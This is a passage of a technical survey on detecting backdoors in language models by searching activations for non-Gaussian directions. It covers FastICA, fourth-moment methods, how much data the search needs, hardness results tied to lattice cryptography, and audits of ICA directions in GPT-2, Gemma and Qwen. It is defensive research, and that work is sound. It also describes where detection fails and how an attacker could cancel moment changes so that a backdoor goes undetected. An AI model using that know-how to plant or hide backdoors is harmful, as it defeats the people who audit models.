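The simplest way to improve a direction is to work out which small change raises the score fastest, take a step that way, and repeat. FastICA, the most widely used algorithm for independent component analysis, takes much larger steps and has no step size to tune. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, give its update for a direction w and whitened data z:

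w̃ = E[z G′(w·z)] − E[G″(w·z)] w

w ← w̃ / |w̃|

The first term is an average of the activations, each weighted by G′ of its current projection. If G(s) = s⁴, the weight is 4s³, so activations far out along w strongly influence the update. If G is log cosh, the weight is tanh(s), which never exceeds one. The second term subtracts a multiple of the current direction. For Gaussian data the two terms cancel on average, so the difference reflects only the non-Gaussian part of the data. The second line restores w to length one.

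The two-cluster model shows how much the subtraction matters. Let v be the true direction in whitened space, κ the excess kurtosis along it, and c the cosine between w and v. With G(s) = s⁴, the first term averages to

4(3w + κc³v)

and the second term removes 12w. Only 4κc³v is left. With unlimited data, a single update would therefore land exactly on the true direction from any starting point not at right angles to it. In the 768-dimensional example κ is 23.5 and a typical random start has a cosine of 0.036, so κc³ is only 0.0011. Without the subtraction, 3w would swamp this, and each step would raise the cosine by only about 1 percent. If κ is negative, the update lands on −v, which gives the same projection with its sign reversed. FastICA therefore works for both signs of kurtosis without the defender choosing one.

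Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues (2005), in *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, arrived at the same update from another direction. They suppose that whitened data are Gaussian except within some subspace, and prove that for any smooth function h the vector

β(h) = E[z h(z) − ∇h(z)]

lies in that subspace. Setting h(z) = G′(w·z) gives the FastICA update. This explains why so many choices of G work, as Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, had shown earlier. Each one gives a vector in the right subspace, apart from sampling error.

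In a finite pool, the Gaussian parts don't cancel exactly, and the remaining error can easily exceed a useful term of 0.0011. The direction then changes with little relation to the trigger, during what Ricci and colleagues call the search phase. Starting from an actual activation instead of a random direction can shorten this phase.

### One direction at a time or all at once

A trigger direction may not be the first that the search finds, so the defender has to keep looking. The one-at-a-time approach saves each direction and restricts later searches to directions at right angles to those already saved. In practice, after each update the algorithm subtracts the part of w that lies along them. The parallel approach updates a whole set of directions together, as the rows of a matrix W, and then adjusts them jointly so that they stay perpendicular:

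W ← (WWᵀ)^(−1/2) W

*Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* compares finding directions one at a time with finding them in parallel. Both methods are equally good at separating the non-Gaussian directions as a group from Gaussian noise, but the parallel method is generally better at recovering individual directions. With the one-at-a-time method, the defender can also use each new direction to test whether anything non-Gaussian remains, and so decide when to stop. Liu and Han use parallel FastICA with log-cosh.

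Both approaches force the directions to be perpendicular in whitened space, but if a trigger occurs only in one kind of text, its direction isn't quite perpendicular to the direction for that kind of text. Suppose 10 percent of inputs are emails and a tenth of the emails contain the trigger. Then the correlation between being an email and containing the trigger is 0.30. If the search finds a perfect email direction first, the best trigger direction it can still reach has a cosine of 0.95 with the true one. The loss is small here, but it grows as the trigger becomes more common within its category or as the search removes more related directions.

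### Eigenvectors of fourth-moment matrices

Some methods avoid the step-by-step search. The simplest is FOBI, which Jean-François Cardoso introduced in 1989. It computes the matrix

B = E[|z|² z zᵀ]

and takes its eigenvectors. If the whitened data consist of independent components, each component is an eigenvector of B, with an eigenvalue of d + 2 plus its excess kurtosis. In the 768-dimensional example, the trigger direction would have an eigenvalue of 793.5 and all the others 770. Length variation that affects every direction equally would multiply all the eigenvalues by the same factor, so it wouldn't create a false direction.

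FOBI needs no starting point and can't get stuck. But measuring a 3 percent gap between eigenvalues requires a large pool, and FOBI can't separate two directions with equal kurtosis. It also has the same blind spot at 21.1 percent. Radojičić and colleagues use it only to supply starting directions for an iterative search.

More elaborate methods use more of the fourth-order information. JADE looks for the rotation that comes closest to making many fourth-cumulant matrices diagonal at once. Javed works with the full d² × d² fourth-cumulant matrix of whitened data and tests how close a single direction comes to accounting for all of it. This is feasible for ten stocks, the largest real example in the paper, but for 768 neurons the matrix would have about 350 billion entries.

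### Local optima and restarts

An iterative search stops at a local optimum, a direction that scores better than its neighbours but not necessarily better than all others. Radojičić and colleagues call projection pursuit "notoriously prone" to stopping at local optima. Some of these come from sampling noise, but others reflect real structure in the data. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that data made of n independent components have 2n local maxima, two for each component, in opposite directions. If a layer has hundreds of non-Gaussian features, most starting points will lead to one of those features, and a strong ordinary feature may score higher than the trigger. A defender should therefore keep every distinct direction the search finds, not just the highest-scoring one.

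More restarts don't always help. Grozavescu and Girolami simulated two clusters at eleven combinations of dimension and sample size, and measured the weakest signal at which the search found the right direction. Using 512 times as many restarts changed this threshold by less than 6 percent in every case, so the limit there came from the data rather than the optimiser. But they had confined the search to the small subspace that contained the signal, so a search through all of activation space might benefit more.

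Changing the optimiser or index can also help the search escape a bad optimum. *REPPlab* recommends trying several of each, and Duembgen combines a global search with local improvement. A direction found with several indices is less likely to be an artefact of one of them, but it could still be an ordinary feature.

### Projection pursuit, ICA and non-Gaussian component analysis

Methods that rely on quite different assumptions about the data can use the same algorithm. Projection pursuit relies on almost none, so when it returns a direction, we can conclude only that the data look unusual along it.

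ICA assumes that the data are a linear mixture of statistically independent components, at most one of them Gaussian, and tries to recover them all. Independence is much stronger than zero correlation, because it means that knowing one component reveals nothing about any other. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if this assumption fails, an ICA algorithm still returns projection pursuit directions. The email example suggests that it probably does fail to some extent for activations. Standard ICA also returns at most d directions, while a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can contain many more.

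Non-Gaussian component analysis assumes that all the structure lies in a subspace of a few dimensions and that the rest is Gaussian noise. The components inside the subspace may depend on each other in any way, so the method can recover only the subspace, not individual directions within it. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the subspace by computing β(h) for many functions h and taking the principal components of the resulting vectors. This lets them combine functions suited to heavy tails with others suited to flat or two-peaked distributions, instead of choosing one index. They must choose the subspace's dimension in advance.

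For the idealised backdoor, two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, all three methods find a single non-Gaussian direction plus independent Gaussian noise. Their results differ once a model has many ordinary features. If those features fill only a small subspace, non-Gaussian component analysis could reduce 768 dimensions to perhaps a few dozen, and the defender could search for the trigger there. If they fill the whole space, there are no Gaussian dimensions to discard, and the defender has a long list of directions to inspect.

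## How much data the search needs and when it invents structure

With too few inputs, projection pursuit finds striking structure in pure noise. Suppose a defender has n activations in d dimensions, and n is no larger than d + 1. The activations will almost always be affinely independent, which means that none of them lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. The defender can then pick any target values t₁, …, tₙ and solve

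w·xᵢ + b = tᵢ

for a vector w and an offset b, because there are n equations and d + 1 unknowns. Set the target to 1 for one activation and 0 for all the others. The projection onto w then consists of two clusters with no spread, one of which contains a share p = 1/n of the pool. For clusters like these, the two-cluster formula reduces to

kurt = 1/(pq) − 6 = n²/(n − 1) − 6 ≈ n − 5

With 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, there is generally a direction that separates any one activation from the other 499, even if the data has no real structure. Each of these 500 false directions has an excess kurtosis of about 495. A direction that perfectly separates a backdoor firing on five of the 500 inputs would score only 95, so a search that maximizes kurtosis would rank all 500 false directions above it.

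Whitening makes matters worse because it erases everything that distinguishes one pool of activations from another. The covariance matrix of n activations has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so the defender can whiten only within n − 1 dimensions. There, every activation ends up with a squared length of n − 1 and an inner product of −1 with every other activation. The activations therefore form the corners of the same simplex whether or not the pool contained a backdoor, so no projection index can distinguish the two cases.

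### How false structure fades as the pool grows

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied projections of structureless Gaussian data as the dimension d and the sample size n grow together. If d/n grows without limit, some projection of the data can look like any given distribution. If d/n approaches a positive constant, projections can look like some non-Gaussian distributions but not others. Every projection looks Gaussian only if d/n shrinks to zero.

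They also showed that projections onto directions involving only a few of the d variables look Gaussian in the limit. A defender who expects a trigger to show up in a few neurons can therefore search only those directions, with much less risk of a false discovery.

A search that maximises kurtosis needs even more data than these results suggest. Bickel and colleagues look at the share of points below each value, which a single point barely affects, but kurtosis averages fourth powers, so one distant point can raise it a lot. In a whitened pool, the typical activation has length √d. When the pool is projected onto that activation's direction, the activation lands at √d and alone adds d²/n to the kurtosis. The pool therefore has to be large compared with d², not just d. Grozavescu and Girolami use this argument too, and in 256 dimensions of pure noise they found a direction with an excess kurtosis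 of 88.

They also ran minimum-kurtosis searches on Gaussian noise with 4 to 252 dimensions and 400 to 25,600 points. The lowest excess kurtosis they found was about

−6.36 √(d/n)

until it approached the minimum of −2. The table applies both calculations to pools of activations. Its last column extrapolates well beyond 252 dimensions, so those figures are only rough.

| Dimensions | Activations | False maximum (at least) | False minimum (about) |
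|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10,000 | 58 | −1.8 |
| 768 | 100,000 | 5.9 | −0.56 |
| 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 1,700 | near −2 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 170 | −1.3 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 17 | −0.41 |

In the earlier example, activations had 768 dimensions, 1 percent of them were triggered, and the backdoor scored 23.5 along its true direction. In a pool of 10,000 activations, nearly every ordinary activation gives a false direction that scores about 58. The backdoor scores higher than these false directions only when the pool exceeds about 25,000 activations, or about 710,000 if activations have 4,096 dimensions.

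Real activations are likely to need more data than the calculations indicate. An activation twice as long as a typical one adds 16 times as much to the kurtosis along its own direction. The calculations also assume independent inputs, but tokens from the same document have related activations, so a million tokens from a thousand documents provide less information than a million tokens from a million documents.

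A defender can suppress the single-activation directions by clipping extreme projected values before taking fourth powers. In their proofs, Grozavescu and Girolami clip at a multiple of √(8 log n). If the multiple is one, the threshold for 10,000 activations is about 8.6 standard deviations. Clipping there reduces the false score of 58 to about 0.6 but barely affects the backdoor, whose triggered inputs lie about seven standard deviations out after whitening. The log-cosh index also helps because the single-activation direction changes its average only about a fifth as much as the backdoor does. Neither method removes false directions that many activations create together.

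### Why held-out data can't rescue the search

A search for low kurtosis can find false clusters even with a perfect optimiser. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that if the number of points, n, is even and the data contain at least n − 1 dimensions of Gaussian noise, some direction within the noise splits the points into two equal clusters with no spread, which gives the minimum score of −2. The construction is the same as before, with targets of 1 for half the points and −1 for the rest. There are more than 10¹⁴⁸ ways to split 500 activations in half, and each gives a direction that scores −2.

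These directions are at right angles to the true one, and their excess kurtosis is zero on fresh data. Real clusters have some spread, so the true direction can't score as low as they do in the original sample, and a search that finds the global minimum always returns a wrong direction.

The usual defence against overfitting is sample splitting, which means searching one part of the data and scoring the result on the rest. Grozavescu and Girolami tested this on two equal clusters that overlapped so heavily that even an ideal classifier, which knew everything about the clusters, would misplace 24 percent of the points. They added as many as 240 columns of noise to the 16-dimensional data. The extra columns made no difference to the ideal classifier, but as their number increased, the direction the search returned became nearly perpendicular to the true one.

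Held-out data exposed the failure, because these directions had excess kurtosis near zero on it. With 800 held-out points, a false direction could still score higher than the true one by chance. The true direction scored higher with 12,800 held-out points, but the search had never found it. Doubling the number of points in both parts of the data barely changed the direction the search returned.

A defender should still hold out data, because this prevents false alarms. But even if every candidate fails the held-out test, the model may still have a backdoor, because the search may have had too little data to find the right direction. The defender can check for this by planting an artificial cluster of known size in the pool and seeing whether the search recovers it.

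### Searching fewer dimensions

Grozavescu and Girolami address this by searching a smaller space. In their model, the signal passes through a known linear map before noise is added, so they know which r dimensions could contain it. Mixing a direction from this subspace with a direction from the noise outside it multiplies the first direction's excess kurtosis by λ², where λ is the share of the mixture's variance that comes from the subspace. Since λ is at most one, mixing in noise can only bring the true excess kurtosis closer to zero. Restricting the search to the subspace therefore loses nothing, whether the search is for negative or positive kurtosis.

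The gain can be large. If a defender could cut 768 dimensions to 32, the single-activation score in a pool of 10,000 would fall from about 58 to 0.1, and the false minimum would rise from −1.8 to about −0.36. For the clipped index, Grozavescu and Girolami prove that the number of inputs sufficient to find a direction with excess kurtosis κ grows roughly as

(dimensions searched) / κ²

apart from logarithms and constants. Without clipping, their bound can grow with the square of the number of dimensions searched.

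In a neural network, the signal subspace isn't known in advance. Low-rank fine-tuning might provide one, because it changes each weight matrix only within a few dimensions. A defender with the original weights could compute those dimensions and search the layer's output there. This would work only if the fine-tuning introduced the backdoor and the trigger signal stayed within the changed dimensions. Grozavescu and Girolami don't test anything like this.

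Otherwise the defender has to estimate the subspace, and principal components are the obvious tool. Grozavescu and Girolami compared how weak a signal two procedures could handle. The first searched for minimum kurtosis in the true subspace, which they supplied. The second estimated the subspace from principal components, and they measured when it captured the true direction to within about 15 degrees. Signal strength is the factor by which the linear map scales the gap between the clusters, so a procedure that works at a lower strength is better.

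| Dimensions | Inputs | Threshold, kurtosis in the known subspace | Threshold, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 0.92 | 2.20 |
| 128 | 4,096 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 262,144 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 32 | 262,144 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

Principal components did worse than kurtosis when there were many dimensions and little data, but they improved faster with more data. In theory, detecting a signal half as strong takes 16 times as much data with principal components and 256 times as much with kurtosis, because variance depends on the square of the signal and kurtosis on its fourth power. Across 11 combinations of dimension d and sample size n, the weakest signal detectable with kurtosis, divided by the weakest detectable with principal components, grew as (n/d²) to the power 0.156, reasonably close to the predicted 0.125.

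The two methods performed equally well at about n = 0.6d², or 350,000 inputs for 768 dimensions, but this figure isn't reliable enough to plan around. It ranged from 0.3d² to 1.2d² depending on how precisely the direction had to be recovered, and dropped to 0.006d² when the clusters supplied the largest component. The threshold for kurtosis also grew faster with the number of dimensions searched than the leading term of the theory predicts, with an exponent of 0.325 instead of 0.125. When the researchers scored the methods by how well they classified points instead of by the direction they found, the scaling largely disappeared.

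Principal components could compete at all only because Grozavescu and Girolami whitened with the covariance of the noise, leaving the extra variance from the clusters in place. Whitening with a trusted set, unlike whitening with the whole pool, also keeps it, and then the leading principal component starts to line up with the trigger direction once

pqD² > √(d/n)

where D is the distance between the clusters. The backdoor in the 768-dimensional example adds 0.99 to the variance, so in this idealised model about 800 activations are enough for the first trace of alignment. At a triggered share of 0.1 percent it takes about 77,000. These numbers assume that the trusted set gives the exact covariance of normal activations, which would itself require many more trusted activations than dimensions. Any other difference between the pool and the trusted set could also produce a large component. Spectral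 signatures rely on the same kind of extra variance.

### Finding a rare cluster from its own members

A different index and a better starting point can reduce the data needed. *Recovering Imbalanced Clusters via Gradient-Based Projection Pursuit* (Eppert, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies whitened data that are Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that direction, a fraction p of the points lie at √((1 − p)/p) and the rest at −√(p/(1 − p)), so the projection has mean zero and variance one.

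Their index is the average of max(0, y)², which counts only positive values. It equals 0.5 for any symmetric projection with unit variance, and 1 − p along the planted direction. Because it grows with the square of y instead of the fourth power, single activations distort it less than they distort kurtosis. In the 768-dimensional example with 10,000 activations, the backdoor direction scores 0.71, and the single-activation direction that beat it on kurtosis scores 0.54.

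The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take about 1/p activations, or several times that number, and use the direction of each as a starting point.
2. For each start, compute the gradient of the index on a fresh batch of data, remove the part that lies along the current direction, take a large step and rescale to length one.
3. Repeat for a number of steps proportional to log d, and keep the direction with the best score.
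4. Refine that direction with smaller steps.

Starting the search from activations helps because some of them belong to the rare cluster. With d = 4,096 and p = 0.02, one start in 50 comes from a triggered input, and its cosine with the true direction is about 1/√(pd), or 0.11, compared with about 0.016 for a random direction. The fresh batches keep the search from repeatedly fitting the same sampling noise, and they add little to the total data needed because the search takes few steps.

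Eppert and colleagues prove that for shares between 1/√d and one half, about

d²p²

inputs are sufficient, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that below about d^1.5·p inputs, low-degree polynomials can't reliably distinguish the planted data from pure noise. These are tests that compute a polynomial of the data whose degree grows only slightly faster than log d, and many theorists use them as a stand-in for efficient algorithms in general. If that substitution is valid, no efficient algorithm can find the direction with less data.

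For d = 4,096 and p = 0.02, the algorithm needs about 6,700 inputs and the lower bound is about 5,200, so there is little room for improvement at this share. The two figures differ by a factor of p√d, which reaches about 19 at a share of 30 percent, where the algorithm needs 1.5 million inputs and the lower bound is about 79,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which could easily multiply them by ten or more. The theorem's range starts at a share of 1/√d, which is 1.56 percent for d = 4,096, so 2 percent is barely inside it. In 768 dimensions the range starts at 3.6 percent, so the theorem doesn't cover the 1 percent example.

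The best method depends on the shape of the hidden distribution. If the rare points split evenly between two opposite extremes, the positive-side index equals 0.5 and is useless. For that case, Eppert and colleagues use kurtosis and prove that about d³p⁴ inputs are sufficient, while eigenvector methods such as FOBI need only about d²p². In their simulations with 300 dimensions and 10 percent rare points, the positive-side index did best on the one-sided cluster, and the eigenvector method on the two-sided one. A defender who doesn't know what the anomaly looks like should run both.

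Eppert and colleagues also tried two real datasets. One was FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of ten types of clothing. The other contained 561 summary measurements from smartphones carried by 30 people who were walking, sitting, lying down and so on. The researchers reduced both to 100 dimensions with principal components, ran the search from 500 starting points and kept the 30 best directions. On held-out data, they then tested how much a simple threshold along each direction revealed about the labels, which the search hadn't used.

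With little training data, the positive-side index beat every other method on both datasets. On 600 FashionMNIST images, it found directions along which one type of clothing lay far out on one side and most of the others lay near zero. With much more data, some other indices did better when their optimisation succeeded. The search can therefore recover real categories from a few hundred examples, but these categories were much easier to find than a typical backdoor would be. Each type of clothing makes up a tenth of the dataset, and enough of the differences between types evidently survived the reduction to 100 dimensions.

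### Why rarity helps only in the model

The formula d²p² falls as p falls because Eppert and colleagues fix the variance along the planted direction at one, which forces a smaller cluster to lie further away. In a real backdoor, the distance that triggered activations shift depends on the model and the attack, and poisoning fewer examples doesn't increase it. The formula therefore doesn't show that rarer backdoors are easier to find.

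This table shows the gap between the cluster centres after whitening, for the planted model and for a backdoor that always shifts activations by 10 standard deviations.

| Triggered share | Gap in the planted model | Gap for a fixed shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 9.5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.95 |

The two columns agree while pqD² is much larger than one, because the backdoor then supplies nearly all the variance along its direction. For a shift of 10, they diverge at a poisoning rate of around 1 percent. Below that rate, making the backdoor rarer hardly changes how far the triggered inputs are from the rest, but leaves fewer of them to find. TrojAI's final report mentions a poisoning rate of 0.005 percent, at which the triggered inputs would be 141 standard deviations from the rest under the planted model. So d²p² is a reasonable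 guide for moderately rare triggers with large shifts, but far too optimistic for very rare ones.

### What efficient algorithms can't find

Some hidden structure is too hard to find even with plenty of data. The difficulty depends on how many moments of the hidden distribution match those of a Gaussian. Whitening always makes the first two match, so the third (skewness) is the first that can differ. If the first k − 1 moments match and the kth differs, broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(k/2) inputs.

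A simple test shows where this number comes from. Take every pair of activations and compute a degree-k polynomial of the pair that averages zero for Gaussian noise. If the kth moment differs from the Gaussian value by λ, each pair contributes about λ² on average, plus random variation of about d^(k/2). Over n²/2 pairs the contributions add up to something like n²λ², while the random parts mostly cancel and leave about n·d^(k/2). The structure becomes visible when n exceeds roughly

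d^(k/2) / λ²

Eppert and colleagues' planted cluster has a skewness of about 1/√p for small p. So λ² is about 1/p, and the formula gives d^1.5·p, which is their lower bound. For a mismatch of λ = 1, the formula gives the following.

| First moment that differs | Example | Inputs, d = 768 | Inputs, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| third | one small cluster to one side | 21,000 | 260,000 |
| fourth | two equal clusters | 590,000 | 17 million |
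| sixth | a shape designed to match five moments | 450 million | 69 billion |

Much smaller pools of inputs contain enough information to identify the right direction. With a number of inputs proportional to the dimension d, a defender could in principle find it by checking a fine grid of directions covering the whole sphere. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, so no computer could finish the search in 768 dimensions.

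Researchers have proved this barrier for several families of algorithms. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of it for statistical-query algorithms, which can use the data only through approximate averages of bounded functions. This family includes many spectral, moment-based and local search techniques, and covers most of the ideas behind projection pursuit. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a powerful family of convex optimisation methods also fails with slightly fewer than d^(k/2) inputs, unless the methods run for longer than any polynomial in d.

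The exact exponent varies by family. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, studied tests that compare an arbitrary low-degree polynomial of the data with a threshold. For some specially chosen distributions whose first m moments match, such a test needs only about d^(m/4) inputs, roughly the square root of the usual number. They also proved that these tests can't do much better in general. A well-designed test may therefore need far less data, but the amount still grows rapidly with m.

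### Gaussian pancakes and lattice reduction

A distribution can match a Gaussian's moments almost exactly and still have a very different shape. Suppose the projection onto a hidden direction takes only whole-number values, with probabilities proportional to the height of the bell curve at each. A histogram along that direction would show isolated spikes, yet the skewness is zero and the excess kurtosis is about 0.000008. A defender would need about 350 billion inputs to distinguish that kurtosis from zero, even if they knew the true direction. Packing the values closer together makes the moments match even better.

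If each spike has a small Gaussian spread, the data form thin parallel layers in d dimensions, called Gaussian pancakes. Finding the direction in which they are stacked is closely related to a continuous version of learning with errors (LWE), a standard problem in cryptography. In LWE, someone has to recover a secret list of numbers from many linear equations whose answers contain small errors. The equations use remainders, so their values repeat like the hours on a clock. In the continuous version, the evenly spaced layers provide this repetition.

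The thickness of the layers is essential. If they have none, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, show how to find the direction efficiently from only 2d inputs, regardless of how many moments match. In the simplest case, the hidden values are whole numbers and the defender has d + 1 activations. These satisfy a linear relation

c₁x₁ + … + c_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0

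whose coefficients the defender can compute. Projecting onto the hidden direction turns each activation into an unknown whole number, and these numbers satisfy the same relation. An algorithm called LLL, which finds short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points), recovers the whole numbers. Solving a set of linear equations then gives the direction. The method escapes the barriers above because it exploits exact arithmetic relations that averages and low-degree polynomials don't capture.

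The lattice method also tolerates almost no noise. Errors must be exponentially small in d, and for d = 768, 2⁻⁷⁶⁸ is about 10⁻²³¹. Computers usually store activations with at most about seven significant digits, so rounding alone would make the method fail. Lattice methods technically apply to Eppert and colleagues' planted model, because its clusters have no spread along the hidden direction. Eppert and colleagues point out that small random changes to the cluster positions make these methods fail, while their own analysis still holds.

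For pancakes with some thickness, the evidence of hardness is stronger than the failure of known algorithms. Researchers have proved that an efficient algorithm for certain pancake distributions would break learning with errors (LWE), a problem most cryptographers believe is hard. The proofs assume that LWE can't be solved even in somewhat more than polynomial time.

That belief came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic shared new attacks on lattice problems found by an internal version of its Claude model. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) explains in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the main result is a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attacks by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice cryptosystems, and no better quantum attacks on systems that use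 unstructured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the four papers support the security of lattice-based encryption. The pancake results rely on LWE without the extra structure, so their assumption still stands as of December 2026, although nobody has proved it.

Cryptographic work uses this kind of hardness to show that undetectable backdoors can exist. Ordinary data poisoning is unlikely to create one by accident, because it shifts a small group of inputs to one side, which changes the skewness. To make the backdoor undetectable, an attacker would have to arrange the activations to cancel that change and the changes in the higher moments.

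## What non-Gaussian directions in language models turn out to be

Each layer of a small language model has hundreds of strongly non-Gaussian directions, and nearly all of those that researchers have inspected correspond to ordinary features of text. The best evidence comes from Liu and Han, who fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base and had experts identify what the directions respond to. They weren't looking for backdoors, but a defender would have to search through directions like these to find one.

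### Getting ICA to converge

Liu and Han took their activations from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Standard FastICA, run on a million activations per layer, converged for only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers.

A few tokens have activations with far larger norms than the rest, which distorts both the whitening and FastICA's updates. Some directions also change very slowly, or swing back and forth without settling. FastICA normally stops only when every direction has almost stopped changing, so a few that haven't can make a layer count as not converged even when hundreds of others have settled.

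Liu and Han made three changes:

1. Divide every activation by its length before centring and whitening.
2. If some directions never settle, accept the layer anyway once 95 percent of them have, and flag the rest as unstable.
3. If that fails too, halve the number of directions and start again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of the 12 GPT-2 layers passed with the first two changes.

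| Activations | Every direction must settle | 95 percent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by length | 8 | 10 |

Together, these two changes also cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. Halving the number of directions makes FastICA work on difficult layers, but FastICA usually reduces the number by keeping only the leading principal components, which can discard the trigger.

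Convergence doesn't show that the directions are real. Nine layers met the strict convergence rule with only 1,000 normalised activations per layer, while eight did with a million. In 768 dimensions, a sample of 1,000 contains false directions with an excess kurtosis of at least 590.

Dividing activations by their length also removes the effect of any trigger that only changes their length, but mostly preserves the effect of one that changes their direction. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, the triggered inputs would still lie about 9.4 standard deviations from the rest, down from 10. A defender can normalise the activations for the search, but keep the original lengths separately and check them for outliers.

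### How non-Gaussian the directions are

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of activations along random directions, the dictionary directions of public sparse autoencoders, and their own ICA directions. In all three models, activations were close to Gaussian along the random directions, less Gaussian along the sparse autoencoder directions, and least Gaussian along the ICA directions.

ICA was bound to find non-Gaussian directions, because it selects for them. The result for sparse autoencoders is more informative, since their training rewards accurate reconstruction from few directions, not kurtosis. It suggests that non-Gaussian shape is a common property of the features a model uses. Random directions were near-Gaussian, as the Diaconis–Freedman theorem predicts, and normalising the activations removed most of the heavy tails that differences in their length would have added.

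Sampling noise can't explain the larger scores. With a million activations, the false maximum from single activations is about 0.6 for GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, and 4 to 5 for the other two models, which have a little over 2,000. Many ICA directions score in the dozens or hundreds.

ICA and sparse autoencoders find only some of the same directions. For each ICA direction, Liu and Han looked up the closest one in the public dictionary for that layer. In nine examples chosen to span the range, the cosine similarity ran from 0.08 to 0.75. In the three weakest matches, the dictionary feature didn't respond to the text that most strongly activated the ICA direction. A defender who already has a dictionary for a model could therefore learn something more from running ICA.

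### What the directions respond to

To find out what the directions represent, Liu and Han sampled 50 at random from each model. For each direction, an annotator read the text around the highest-scoring tokens, proposed a label and wrote new prompts to test it. The test included prompts that should activate the direction if the label was right, and closely matched prompts that should not.

The annotators found a usable label for 142 of the 150 directions and were highly confident in 127. A second expert then tested those 127 labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. This expert had seen the original labels, so the test wasn't blind, but the directions clearly respond in predictable ways to text that wasn't used to fit ICA.

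One GPT-2 direction responds to the word "after". In a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, "after" scored −22.7 (the sign is arbitrary). Replacing it with "through" changed the score to 1.5. Another direction responds to text about video games. Advice on when to fight a dragon scored 21.5, while a sentence of the same form about when to leave a dinner scored 0.16.

Liu and Han also measured how much context each direction needs. They took the tokens on which a direction scored more than half its maximum, usually about 20. They ran the model on each of these tokens alone, then with one preceding token, and so on up to 11 tokens in total. They recorded the shortest text for which the direction was again among the 15 strongest at that position, with the same sign.

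Directions with high kurtosis tended to need less context. The rank correlation between kurtosis and the amount of context needed ranged from −0.41 to −0.50, depending on the model. The table shows some of the audited directions, including the seven with the highest kurtosis.

| Responds to | Model and layer | Excess kurtosis | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "after" | GPT-2, 0 | 298 | 1 |
| "end" | Qwen, 2 | 268 | 1.1 |
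| "data" | Gemma, 2 | 234 | 1 |
| "any" | GPT-2, 0 | 194 | 1 |
| "down" | Qwen, 1 | 191 | 1 |
| "As" with a capital | Qwen, 1 | 186 | 1 |
| a memorised string in code (low confidence) | Qwen, 23 | 184 | 11 or more |
| video games | GPT-2, 10 | 31 | 3.2 |
| immigration policy | Gemma, 24 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| cryptography and computer security | Gemma, 20 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| accusations of bad behaviour | Gemma, 12 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

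Six of the eight directions that nobody could label are close to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2. So the most non-Gaussian directions are mostly the easiest to explain.

### Why a backdoor would be hard to pick out

A defender who ranks directions by kurtosis and inspects only the top few would probably miss a backdoor like the one in the 768-dimensional example, which has an excess kurtosis of 23.5. Half of the 50 GPT-2 directions in the audit score higher. At that rate, a full set of 768 directions for one layer would include nearly 400 ordinary ones that rank above the backdoor.

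Kurtosis is high for directions that separate a small, distant cluster from the other points, and language produces many such clusters. The two-cluster formula gives a score of 298 when the clusters are sharp and well separated and the smaller one contains about one point in 300. A direction that responded cleanly to any word of that frequency would therefore score as highly as the "after" direction, whether or not the word was a trigger.

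The trigger may be an ordinary word. Some of the backdoored models in *ToxScreen* respond to the token "pls", and a clean model presumably also has a direction for "pls". An annotator who found this direction in a backdoored model would label it correctly without noticing the backdoor. A trigger based on subject matter may be harder to find. The models that turn negative about a famous person probably represent that person with a direction more like the ones for immigration policy or cryptography, which have much lower excess kurtosis than the directions for common words.

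Directions that break the usual pattern may deserve attention first. Only two of the 150 had an excess kurtosis above 23.5 and needed at least 11 tokens of context. One responds to the memorised string in the table, and the other to apostrophes in a pattern that the annotator couldn't identify. A long trigger phrase that a model had memorised might well look like the memorised string. But nobody has tested this combination of criteria as a filter for backdoors, and it would miss one-word triggers.

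### Separating suspicious directions from ordinary ones

A defender with a clean version of the model, such as the base model before fine-tuning, can run the same text through both models and compare the scores along each direction. This is Dayal's proposal to replace the Gaussian with a second dataset. The "after" direction should have similar scores in both models, so the defender can set it aside despite its kurtosis of 298. If "pls" is the trigger, its direction may also have similar scores in early layers, which mostly represent the word itself. The difference should appear in later layers, where the model responds to the word with the attacker's behaviour.

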